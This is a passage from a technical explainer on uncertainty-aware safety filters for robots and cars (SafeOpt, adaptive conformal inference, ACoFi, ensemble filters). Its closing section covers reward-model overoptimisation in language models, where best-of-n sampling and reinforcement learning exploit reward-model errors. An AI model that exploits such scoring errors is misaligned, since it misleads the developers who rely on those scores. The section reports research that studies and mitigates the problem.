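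UNISafe guards only against moves that the ensemble flags as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues point out that a world model can also be wrong about familiar moves, and they assume that the robot starts in a familiar state and meets no unexpected disturbances. In later tests by other groups, UNISafe sometimes stalled. It also missed a change in how the car moved when Cao and Bansal tested it on a slippery patch.

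### Worst-case futures in a world model

UNISafe also leaves out randomness that the world model captures, because its value function is based on average outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, address this by including the worst-case disturbance in the latent. Their example is a car whose steering randomly reverses, so a right turn may become a left turn into an obstacle. Driving straight is safe because there is no turn to reverse. Wang and colleagues' fallback sometimes does nothing for the same reason.

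Deciding which disturbances to consider is difficult. Unlike a force on a drone, which has a physical meaning, a small change to a latent may describe a scene that could never occur. If any nearby latent could count as the worst case, the calculation might label a safe action unsafe because it includes a future where the straight-driving car swerves into the obstacle. Seo and Bajcsy therefore consider only futures that stay within a calibrated distance of the model's prediction, and exclude latents that look out-of-distribution.

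On a real arm, this reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The method removes unfamiliar predictions from the list of things that might go wrong, whereas UNISafe treats them as failures. The method protects against variation found in the training data, such as a pan that is sometimes oily. A robot that may meet something entirely new therefore still needs a separate check for unfamiliar moves.

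## Collecting data to shrink the region labelled unsafe

An unfamiliar state labelled "unsafe" can be relabelled as more data come in. Collecting data nearby lowers the standard deviation, and if the new scores are high enough, the lower bound rises above the threshold and the label changes to "safe". The most informative states to measure are the ones labelled unsafe, but the system is not allowed to enter them. It can instead measure states just inside the edge of the safe region, because scores there also give information about states just outside it.

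SafeOpt, the method used in the tests of different multipliers, works this way. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for tuning a system by trial and error, so it labels settings, such as how sharply a controller steers, instead of states. Each trial runs the system with one setting and returns a score.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

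The engineer supplies a Gaussian process, a multiplier k, a threshold h, a limit L on how fast the score can change, and a starting set of one or more settings known to be safe. Each round then has five steps:

1. **Update the bounds.** Each setting x has a lower bound l(x) = μ(x) − k·σ(x) and an upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + k·σ(x). SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far, so the safe set never shrinks.
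2. **Admit new settings.** A setting x′ joins the safe set if some x already in the set satisfies l(x) − L·d ≥ h, where d is the distance between them.
3. **Find the expanders.** These are the safe settings whose measurement could enlarge the set. A setting x qualifies if u(x) − L·d ≥ h for at least one setting outside the set.
4. **Find the possible best settings.** These are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set.
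5. **Try the most uncertain setting** from steps 3 and 4, which is the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

Sui and colleagues compared step 5 with the simpler rule of always trying the safe setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, the simpler rule found worse settings on average. It sometimes skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, so the set stopped growing.

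They prove that if L, the multiplier and the starting set are all correct, every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With the same probability, the search eventually finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. They also describe a version that doesn't need L and instead admits settings labelled safe by the lower bound.

### Two rounds by hand

Suppose an engineer uses the version without L to tune how sharply the small car steers, in steps of 0.2. The starting setting is 0, which is safe and scores 1. The Gaussian process has prior mean 0, prior standard deviation 1 and length ℓ = 1. The measurements have no noise, k = 2 and h = 0. The table gives the lower bounds.

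| Setting | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | −0.26 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | −0.65 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | −0.98 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | −1.26 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | −1.48 | −0.58 | −0.42 |

At the start, the safe settings are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The most uncertain is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.38 and an upper bound of 1.69. A score that high would add 0.6 to the safe set, so 0.4 is an expander and the engineer tries it. It scores 1.1, and the safe set grows to include every setting up to 1.0.

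In round 2, the most uncertain safe setting is 1.0, and testing it could also enlarge the safe set. It scores 0.5, well below its predicted mean of 0.94, and only 1.2 joins the set. Expansion slows because the scores are falling towards the threshold. The predicted mean at 1.4 is now −0.09, so that setting is still labelled unsafe, but no longer only for lack of data.

The car never used a setting that was labelled unsafe at the time, but the jump from 0.4 to 1.0 depended on the chosen length ℓ. If the true score varied over distances shorter than ℓ, 1.0 could have been hazardous.

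### Films, spinal stimulation and a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on two sets of recorded data. The first contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users. The researchers used some of the users' ratings to learn 20 numbers describing each film, then recommended films to other users, one at a time for 300 rounds. A recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average of all ratings.

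For one user, SafeOpt started from *Return of the Jedi*, which they had rated 5 out of 5. Its first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. An optimiser with no safety rule recommended a film below the threshold on its fourth try. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe recommendations.

The second data set came from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrical stimulation of the spine can help restore movement, but a bad choice of electrodes can be painful and set back recovery. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, and a configuration counted as unsafe if the muscle response was too weak. SafeOpt explored a large part of the configurations it could safely reach, while the ordinary optimiser soon chose an unsafe one. Sui and colleagues had fitted the kernel to experimental recordings, so the test was probably easier than a first trial on a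 new animal.

In both tests, a single score measured performance and safety. In *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021) scored the two separately for a small quadrotor. Each safety requirement has its own score, and a setting counts as safe only if the lower bounds of all these scores are at least 0. For the quadrotor, they used the version without L and set k to 2.

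They first tuned two settings of a simple controller that had to move the quadrotor 1 m sideways. The only safety requirement was that performance should not fall far below the starting controller's. In 30 flights, the quadrotor never used unsafe settings, and the final controller was much faster and smoother. But 30 flights is a small sample. Even if nearly 10% of flights were unsafe, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 30, assuming the flights were independent.

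The same kind of requirement failed with a more complex controller. SafeOpt tried increasingly aggressive settings, because they reduced the tracking error, until the quadrotor crashed. Performance drops abruptly at a crash, and a Gaussian process that assumes smooth changes cannot predict that. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the quadrotor could tilt. Tilt speed increased gradually before a crash, which gave SafeOpt enough warning to stop expanding the set of settings it treated as safe.

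In a third experiment, the quadrotor flew in a circle with a radius of 1 m. The researchers added speed as an input to the Gaussian process, so data from slow flights also reduced the uncertainty about slightly faster ones. This let them raise the speed from 1 m/s to 1.8 m/s, above which the quadrotor would have strayed too far from the circle.

The kernel's length scale was fixed before the experiments and not refit as data arrived. Refitting to data the algorithm chose can make the bounds too narrow. A length scale that is too short keeps the bounds valid but requires more flights.

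### Where expansion stops

SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap between safe regions. *BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling sound waves driven by heat, gives an example with safe settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15. The best setting was 14, but the search started in the lower range and never reached it. More data would not help, because every route from the lower range to 14 passes through settings that really are unsafe.

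*GoSafe* (2021) crosses such gaps by trying a setting outside the safe set, monitoring the system's state during the trial, and switching to a backup controller before the system breaks a limit. It found separate safe regions for a real pendulum on a rotating arm. The backup controller must work in whatever states the new setting leads to.

A multiplier that is too large can stop the search before its first step, as the valid multiplier did in many of the tests by Fiedler and colleagues. If k is 5 in the steering example, the lower bound at 0.2 is −0.01, so only the starting setting is labelled safe. Measuring that setting again adds no information, because the measurements have no noise. Steps of 0.1 would let the search begin, but it would need more trials.

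The search can also get stuck if the starting score is too low. With k = 2 and a starting score of 0.3 instead of 1, the lower bound at 0.2 is −0.10, which is too low for the search to continue. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes mobile networks, warns about this combination of a poor starting set and a cautious multiplier.

If the starting setting is unsafe, the first trial may already cause a failure, and none of the guarantees apply. The algorithm does not correct the mistake either. The quadrotor version keeps every starting setting in the safe set, however badly it scores. Newer methods still have this requirement. For example, *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) replaces the usual bounds but assumes a safe start. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that simulation or expert knowledge can often supply a setting that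 is safe but performs poorly. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), likewise suggest choosing the starting setting with whatever model of the system is available.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* that SafeOpt can also waste trials, because it explores the whole edge of the safe set even when the best setting is already inside. Their method, GoOSE, takes the setting an ordinary optimiser proposes and collects only the data needed to decide whether that setting is safe. GoOSE can also explore states, where the system is not reset before each trial. To do this safely, it excludes states that are safe in themselves but have no safe way back, such as a dead end too narrow for the car to turn round in.

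In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) change the algorithm to try the safe setting whose measurement is expected to reveal most about whether a setting outside the safe set is safe. This helps when some measurements are noisier than others, because a noisy measurement may reveal little even at a very uncertain setting.

### Tuning the multiplier from violations

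Engineers rarely know enough about a system to calculate a valid multiplier. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, adjust k during the search instead, using the number of unsafe trials so far. The engineer chooses a tolerable share of unsafe trials, α. After each trial, the algorithm updates a running total D:

**new D = old D + η · (v − r)**

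Here v is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η sets the size of the adjustment, and r is a rate slightly stricter than α. The algorithm then picks the k for which a normal variable stays within k standard deviations of its mean with probability D. For example, k is 1.96 when D is 0.95. When D is 0 or less, k is 0, and when D is 1 or more, k is infinite and the algorithm may use only the starting set.

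Suppose α is 10% over 100 trials, η is 2 and D starts at 0, which makes r 8.6%. If the first trial is unsafe, D rises to 1.83, and the next five trials must use the starting set. Each safe trial lowers D by 0.17. If no more violations occur, k then falls to 2.2, then 1.3, and reaches 0 by the thirteenth trial. At k = 0, the rule accepts any setting whose mean score reaches the threshold, however uncertain that score is. During a run of safe trials, the algorithm therefore tries riskier settings until one causes another violation or the search ends.

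An infinite k prevents further violations, so D cannot grow beyond a fixed limit, which caps the number of unsafe trials. In the example, at most 10 of 100 trials can be unsafe, even if the Gaussian process models the system poorly. The cap holds only if the starting set is safe and every violation is visible. When measurements are noisy, the algorithm counts any score below a small positive buffer as a violation, and the cap holds with a chosen probability instead of certainty.

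Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SafeOpt on a synthetic problem where the kernel's length scale was set three times too long. With a target violation rate of 30% over 50 trials, their method stayed within the target throughout. SafeOpt, which aims for no violations, exceeded 30% for much of the run. When the kernel and the norm bound were correct, as SafeOpt assumes, accepting violations gained very little. SafeOpt reached about 83% of the best possible performance with no violations, and the new method reached 84.5% with a 10% target.

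A stricter version of the film test counted any rating below 4 as unsafe. SafeOpt, using a guessed norm bound, made some unsafe recommendations, while the new method kept to each target rate.

### When nobody can observe the violation

In medicine, a treatment may count as unsafe if the patient does worse than they would have under standard care. No one can observe this directly, because each patient receives only one of the two treatments. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method of Zhang and colleagues to such cases.

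They use conformal calibration on past patients to calculate an upper bound on the outcome under standard care. The true outcome exceeds this bound with probability at most ε. A new treatment counts as a violation if its outcome falls below the bound by more than a chosen tolerance. Some violations will go unnoticed because the bound was too low, so the algorithm aims for a stricter rate:

**α′ = (α − ε) / (1 − ε)**

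If α is 5% and ε is 1%, α′ is about 4.04%. The formula assumes that the bound fails no more often among treatments that look safe than among the rest. Subtracting ε from α gives nearly the same value, 4%, without this assumption.

If the new patients differ from the past ones, for example because they are older, the method reweights the past patients. The guarantee then depends on those weights being right. Standard care always counts as safe, so it is the starting set and the fallback.

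Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor and on film ratings, but not on patients. The method kept violations below the target rate, whereas an optimiser without a safety rule far exceeded that rate. Only a few of the violations it detected were real, so it was more cautious than necessary. With a small tolerance, it often defaulted to standard care. Comparisons that involve several estimated outcomes make it stricter still. For example, four estimates with ε = 1% each reduce α′ from 5% to about 1%.

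### What a violation rate gives up

SafeOpt aims to complete a search without any unsafe trials. Methods based on a violation rate cannot aim for zero violations, and they tend to commit some of the violations they are allowed. A limit of 10% over 100 trials permits ten violations, whether each one is a disliked film or a crashed quadrotor. A slight breach of the threshold counts the same as a fatal one, and all the violations could fall on the same group of patients. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

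The update also uses violations after they happen, so the system has to survive them. If the first crash destroys the quadrotor, the remaining trials can't take place, and a limit on the average across trials is useless.

In exchange, the engineer no longer needs the right kernel or norm bound. SafeOpt's guarantee of no violations depends on those assumptions, and with k = 2 it violated the safety constraints in some of the tests by Fiedler and colleagues. Accepting a violation rate is therefore reasonable when a violation does little harm and is visible and reversible, as with film recommendations. For a quadrotor, an engineer could use a violation rate for tracking errors and a strict lower bound, with a tested fallback, for anything that might cause a crash.

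## Adjusting the margin during operation

An engineer who fixes the margin before deployment may see it fail in three ways, each with its own symptoms:

- **The uncertainty estimate stays low while the model is wrong.** The robot's predictions stop matching its sensor readings, but the standard deviation hardly changes.
- **Everything looks unfamiliar.** The fallback controller runs for long stretches, and tasks go unfinished without any failure.
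- **The fallback controller takes over in states it was not trained on.** Failures follow handovers, and a larger margin does not reduce them.

One response is to let the margin follow the errors that the robot observes as it works.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Ordinary conformal calibration sets the margin once and assumes that new states resemble the calibration states. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops that assumption by adjusting the margin after every step. Zhang and colleagues later tuned k from unsafe trials in a similar way.

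The robot has to find out soon after each prediction how wrong it was. It keeps a record of how far its predicted scores have exceeded the scores it then observed. At step t, it subtracts a margin large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of the recorded errors. If the next observed score is still below the resulting lower bound, the step counts as a breach. The method then updates αₜ:

**αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η · (α − eₜ)**

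Here α is the breach rate the engineer will tolerate, η is the step size, and eₜ is 1 after a breach and 0 otherwise. A breach lowers αₜ, so the margin grows to cover more of the past errors. A step without a breach raises αₜ, and the margin shrinks.

Suppose α is 20%, η is 0.05 and the record holds 100 errors spread evenly from 0.01 to 1. The table ignores the small effect of adding new errors to the record.

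| Step | αₜ | Margin | Error at this step | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | yes |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.95 | yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.40 | no |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.30 | no |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.20 | no |

Each breach lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each step without one raises it by 0.01, so four such steps offset one breach. This ratio keeps the long-run breach rate at one in five. If the first five steps are all breaches, αₜ falls to 0, the margin becomes infinite, and the fallback controller takes over until αₜ is positive again.

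With a larger step size, the margin adjusts faster but may swing between too small and too large. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 to predict daily swings in share prices, with a target breach rate of 10%. Their method stayed near the target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed version did not. With those settings, the margin becomes infinite only after 23 breaches in a row. A car that makes 20 checks per second would take over a second to reach that point, which may be too slow near an obstacle.

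### Why a good average can include a crash

After T steps, the share of breaches differs from α by at most:

**(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (T · η)**

When αₜ falls below 0, the margin is infinite, so no breach can occur and αₜ rises again. When αₜ rises above 1, a breach is certain and αₜ falls again, so it never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. Since αₜ is its starting value plus η times the running total of α − eₜ, that total also stays within fixed limits, and the average of α − eₜ over T steps shrinks towards 0 as T grows. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds even if conditions change.

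With α at 20% and η at 0.05, the limit is 17/T. After 1,000 steps, the breach rate must lie between 18.3% and 21.7%. After 20 steps, or one second of driving, the limit is 85 percentage points, so the guarantee allows any breach rate. Over 1,000 steps, 200 breaches would meet the target exactly, but any one of them could be a crash, which would end the run and leave no later steps to bring the average down.

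Like the method of Zhang and colleagues, this one increases the margin only after a breach and reduces it during periods without breaches. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee weaker than those of other conformal methods because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) measured the difference in 200 simulated runs of a robot in a maze. The tests allowed a 30% risk that the model's error would exceed the margin at any step. With adaptive conformal inference, the robot broke its safety condition on only 15.8% of steps on average, but the risk rose above 30% at least once in 99.5% of runs.

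An alternative is to start with a margin known to be large enough and shrink it only as evidence accumulates that a smaller one would suffice. Each smaller candidate margin has a score that starts at 1. In a worked example where the tolerable risk of the error exceeding the margin is 10%, the score is multiplied by 1.05 after each step where the error stays within the candidate and by 0.55 after each step where it does not. The controller can adopt the candidate when the score reaches 20, which takes 62 steps if the error never exceeds the candidate. If the risk were 10% or more at every step, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 would be at most 5%.

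In the maze, no run exceeded the risk limit with this method. Its fastest version averaged 51.3 seconds per trip, compared with 54.4 seconds with the largest margin. However, the engineer has to know a margin that always suffices and a limit on how quickly the risk can change. With looser limits, the margin often hardly shrank.

The standard update also makes the same correction for every breach, however severe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) multiplies eₜ by 1 + β·c, where β is a weight and c ranges from 0 for a harmless breach to 1 for the worst violation. If β is 4 and α is 10%, the worst violation lowers αₜ over five times as much as a harmless breach.

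On MountainCar, a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, this reduced the share of steps outside the safety limits from 5.98% to 1.53% at α = 10%. Much of the gain may simply come from extra caution. The standard method with α at 1% violated the limits on 0.89% of steps, with a lower average cost and slightly better task performance than the new method at 10%.

### ACoFi

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, by Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, introduces adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), which applies the standard update to a learned safety value function. Before each action, the value function predicts the worst score that will follow. One step later, the robot recalculates the value from a new camera image. If the value has dropped from 0.30 to 0.18, the first prediction was 0.12 too high.

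ACoFi records these overestimates and uses them to set the margin. It accepts the main controller's action only if the predicted value exceeds a small fixed threshold by at least that margin. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

In the CarGoal test, a simulated car drives to a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only camera images. The table gives averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The fixed filter uses the same value function with a constant threshold of 0.01.

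| Filter | Steps below the learned safety limit | Steps on the fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 50% | 54.1 | 438.3 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 20% | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, α = 10% | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

Compared with the fixed filter, ACoFi at its strictest setting reduced the steps below the limit from 140 to 20 per 1,000, but goals reached per run fell from 1.16 to 0.80. Chance could explain some of that drop, since the totals were only 29 and 20 goals in 25 runs. At α = 20%, ACoFi reached slightly more goals than the fixed filter, with about a quarter of the steps below the limit. Adding the fixed filter caused most of the lost performance, since the unfiltered car reached about five times as many goals as the car with that filter.

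The first column counts violations of a learned score, not collisions. If the value function is wrong about an obstacle, the car can hit it without adding to the count. The guarantee has the same weakness, because it limits how often the learned value falls below its predicted bound. ACoFi decides only when to use the fallback and does not certify that the fallback is safe.

### When the model is wrong and nothing looks unfamiliar

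ACoFi compares the value function's prediction with the same function's estimate one step later. If both contain the same error, their difference stays small. Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car. Its world model had learned from 1,500 drives on an ordinary floor, and they then added a slippery patch that made the car move 1.5 times as fast.

At 1.5 m/s, the small car from the earlier examples would have a turning radius of 1.2 m instead of 0.8 m. It would have to start turning 1.20 m from the obstacle's centre instead of 1.03 m, so a filter trained at the normal speed would intervene about 17 cm too late.

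In the experiment, ACoFi's measured overestimate stayed at zero for several steps after the car reached the patch, because the value function rated its path as increasingly safe. The margin did not grow, and the car crashed. The car also crashed with UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure. Disagreement among the networks stayed below UNISafe's cut-off until the collision and was no higher on the patch than elsewhere. All the networks had learned how the car moves on the ordinary floor, so they made similar wrong predictions.

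Cao and Bansal's remedy measures the world model's error directly:

1. The world model predicts the next latent.
2. The robot acts, and an encoder computes the actual latent from the new camera image.
3. The distance between the two latents joins a record of past errors.
4. Adaptive conformal inference uses this record to set a radius around the next predicted latent.
5. A search finds the lowest safety value within that radius, and the filter uses it in place of the predicted value.

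Suppose the predicted value is 0.6, the threshold is 0.15 and the value falls by 0.5 per unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. The lowest value within a radius of 0.2 is 0.5, so the action passes. Within a radius of 1, it is 0.1, so the fallback takes over. If the value hardly changes nearby, as it might in an empty room, even a large prediction error has little effect. A margin that depended only on the size of the error would be the same whether the value changed quickly or slowly.

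The radius is capped at a value calibrated on recorded runs because latents far from the prediction may describe impossible scenes. It starts at the cap and can shrink as data accumulate. On the slippery patch, the observed error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

### The stalled arm and the hardware runs

Cao and Bansal also simulated a robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing the time between its steps or by giving it old camera images. UNISafe had the fewest failures but left many runs unfinished. Its disagreement repeatedly crossed the cut-off, so the fallback kept taking over and the arm stalled. The remedy succeeded more often than UNISafe, but it also left more runs unfinished than it did without the disturbances. The main controller had not been trained to resume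 the task after an intervention.

On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions, with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total:

- **Familiar throws:** All four filters prevented many of the failures.
- **Sudden, forceful throws:** The new method and UNISafe still prevented many failures. ACoFi and a latent filter with no uncertainty term prevented few.
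- **Camera images ten steps old:** The new method still prevented many failures, while the best of the other filters prevented half as many.

These were replays, so, like the Jenga test, they could not show the kind of stalling seen in the simulation.

The method reacts only after the world model has made an observable error, which may be too late if the first error causes the accident. It needs about 40 ms per step, compared with 17 to 18 ms for the other filters. That fits within the 67 ms available to this arm but might be too slow for a faster machine. Errors larger than the cap get no more protection than an error at the cap.

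The method's guarantee applies to prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius on at most about 45% of steps in a long run. This assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts intervening. The method also cannot detect errors that do not appear in the latent. In the maze used by Mootz and colleagues, one latent no longer contained the block's position, so a prediction could match the observed latent and still be wrong about the block.

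### When stricter switching leads to unfamiliar states

A larger margin makes the fallback take over earlier, often in states where it has had little training. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, saw signs of this in a simulated overtaking task, where a car had to pass a vehicle ahead while avoiding another in the oncoming lane.

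They trained five safety value functions, each with its own fallback, which differed only in their random starting weights. To calibrate each function, they ran its fallback from 10,000 recorded states and measured how far the outcome fell short of the predicted value. The margin covered 94% of these shortfalls. The table gives the results of 50 trials per filter.

| Filter | Margin | Trials with a violation |
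|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46% |
| Function 3 | 0.87 | 2% |
| Function 4 | 1.04 | 4% |
| Function 5 | 1.16 | 6% |
| Function 1 | 1.61 | 8% |
| Function 2 | 2.37 | 22% |
| All five, choosing a fallback at every step | – | 4% |
| All five, keeping one fallback until the danger passes | – | 6% |

The functions with larger margins had more violations. Tabbara and colleagues think this is partly because the fallbacks were trained mostly on states where the main controller was about to enter danger. With a large margin, the fallback takes over well before that, when the other vehicles are still far away, and it can act unpredictably in those states.

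The table also fits a simpler explanation. The margin measures how far each fallback falls short of its predicted value, so a poor fallback gets a large margin and would lead to more violations whenever it took over. Varying the margin for a single function is a better way to tell the two explanations apart. When Tabbara and colleagues did this, violations did not fall steadily as the margin grew, but with only 50 trials at each setting, random variation could have hidden a trend.

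The ensemble accepts the main controller's action if any one of the five lower bounds is above 0. If none is, it uses the fallback with the highest bound. This makes early handovers rarer than subtracting disagreement does, but one overconfident function can cause the ensemble to accept a dangerous action.

Tabbara and colleagues write that the ensemble matched its best member, function 3, though the ensemble had violations in two trials and function 3 in one. With so few trials, the difference means little. The ensemble had violations in 4% of trials, half its members' average of about 8%, so its main benefit was protection against relying on a bad function. This protection sometimes failed, as an ensemble of only functions 1 and 2 had violations in 12% of trials, compared with 8% for function 1 alone.

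They suggest training the fallback on data collected with several switching thresholds. They also recommend retesting the complete system after calibration, because changing the margin changes which states the robot visits. An engineer who adjusts the margin during operation should leave the adjustment running during this test. If two of 50 independent trials fail, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence.

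### Graded intervention

A filter can also intervene to varying degrees. Borquez and Fisac set the strictness of their race-car filter according to how familiar the main controller's sensor readings are. They measure familiarity with a network trained to reproduce readings from the controller's training tracks. A large error in reproducing the current readings means low confidence.

The filter calculates the clearance that the car's best braking manoeuvre would leave. At full confidence, this clearance may shrink by up to 55% in one step, so a car with 1 m of clearance may lose up to 55 cm. At zero confidence, the limit is 8%, or 8 cm for the same car. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the controller's proposal, so it often makes a small correction instead of handing over completely.

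With good grip, the graded filter averaged 30.2 seconds per lap, compared with 30.4 for the fixed permissive filter and 31.4 for the fixed cautious one. On the slippery track, where the permissive filter had sometimes crashed, the graded filter completed all 60 laps and was half a second faster per lap than the cautious filter.

The confidence measure could not detect the loss of grip. Confidence fell at sharp corners because their shapes were unfamiliar, and those happened to be the places where grip mattered most. On a slippery but familiar corner, the filter would stay permissive. The results all come from simulation, and Borquez and Fisac call them preliminary. An engineer could combine the confidence measure with the observed prediction error, which can respond to a change in how the car moves.

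*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) suggests a simpler two-level arrangement for robots whose filters rely on inferences about other agents. When those inferences are poor, the robot would switch to a conservative filter that does not use them.

### What to log

The operator needs records that distinguish these failures, because the remedies differ. A larger margin may help when the model is wrong, but it makes stalling worse and can trigger the fallback in states where it has rarely been used.

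| Signal to log | Pattern to look for | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error and ensemble disagreement, at every step | Error rises while disagreement stays low | The model is wrong in a way the ensemble does not detect |
| Current margin or radius, and αₜ | The radius stays at its cap, or αₜ stays near 0 | Errors are larger than the calibration data suggested |
| Time and size of each breach | Several large breaches close together | Conditions have changed faster than the margin can adjust |
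| Share of steps on the fallback, longest stretch and unfinished tasks | All three rise without more failures | The robot is stalling |
| Predicted value at each handover, and the lowest score that followed | The outcome is often worse than predicted | The fallback is outside its training |
| Lowest learned score, with contacts and clearances from separate sensors | Contacts occur while the learned score is high | The safety function itself is wrong |

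The mean score and its standard deviation also belong in the log as separate numbers.

An engineer can test a different step size on the recorded errors before changing it on the robot. The result is only a guide, because a different margin would have led the robot to different states.

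## Applying the rule to language models

Two kinds of learned function score text much as the car's safety function scores states. A reward model estimates how much people would like an answer, and developers train language models to produce answers that it scores highly. A guard model labels a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful. An engineer can subtract an uncertainty margin from either score, but deciding what the margin should depend on is harder.

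The car's distance from its training data is measured in metres, but text has no obvious equivalent. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" are nearly the same string, but only the second is about killing an animal. A French translation of either question looks very different but means the same thing. Engineers can compare a network's internal features instead, but these may leave out whatever makes a prompt dangerous.

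Most prompts longer than a few words are also new in their exact wording, so a rule that refused all unfamiliar text would refuse most requests. Refusing can do harm too, for example when a parent asks how much paracetamol is dangerous for a child. With the earlier losses of 99 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the cut-off was a 1% chance of harm. If a false alarm, here a needless refusal, has a loss of 11 instead, the cut-off rises to 10%.

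### How optimisation moves text away from the data

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus an error, so picking the highest score favours answers with large positive errors. If all the answers are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is too high by an average of about 1.0 standard deviations of the error with four answers, and about 3.0 with 512.

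Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. As the number of candidate answers grew, the accuracy of the chosen answers rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. The larger sets contained more wrong answers that the reward model scored highly.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats the process on the new answers. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's answers drift from those of the starting model. This penalty also limits changes that would be real improvements.

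### Combining five scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the average score with two more cautious rules:

**lowest score = min(R₁, …, R₅)**

**penalised score = mean − λ · variance**

Suppose the five models score two answers to the same question, and λ is 0.5.

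| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Odd | 4, 4, 3.5, 3.5, −1 | 2.8 | −1 | 0.97 |

The odd answer has the higher mean score, but the plain one ranks higher under both cautious rules. The penalised score resembles the lower-bound label, but λ multiplies the variance instead of the standard deviation, so its effect depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubles, the variance quadruples, and λ has to be halved to keep the same balance.

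A large λ can give a score that no member supports. With λ = 1.5, the odd answer gets −2.69, although its lowest score is −1. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this with a formula that connects all three rules:

**score = −β · ln( average of exp(−Rᵢ / β) )**

When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches 0, it gives the lowest score. In between, it matches the penalised score with λ = 1/(2β) if the scores follow a normal distribution. The odd answer's scores are not normally distributed, and the full formula gives −0.46 for them when λ = 1.5. Hahami and colleagues also note that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, so the 0.97 in the table is rough.

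The ensemble's variance is meaningful only if its members score from the same zero. Training on preferences determines the difference between two answers' scores but not their level, so two reward models can agree on every preference while one scores every answer 5 points higher. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of four ways to estimate reward uncertainty, describes a training term that pulls scores towards zero to prevent this, and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

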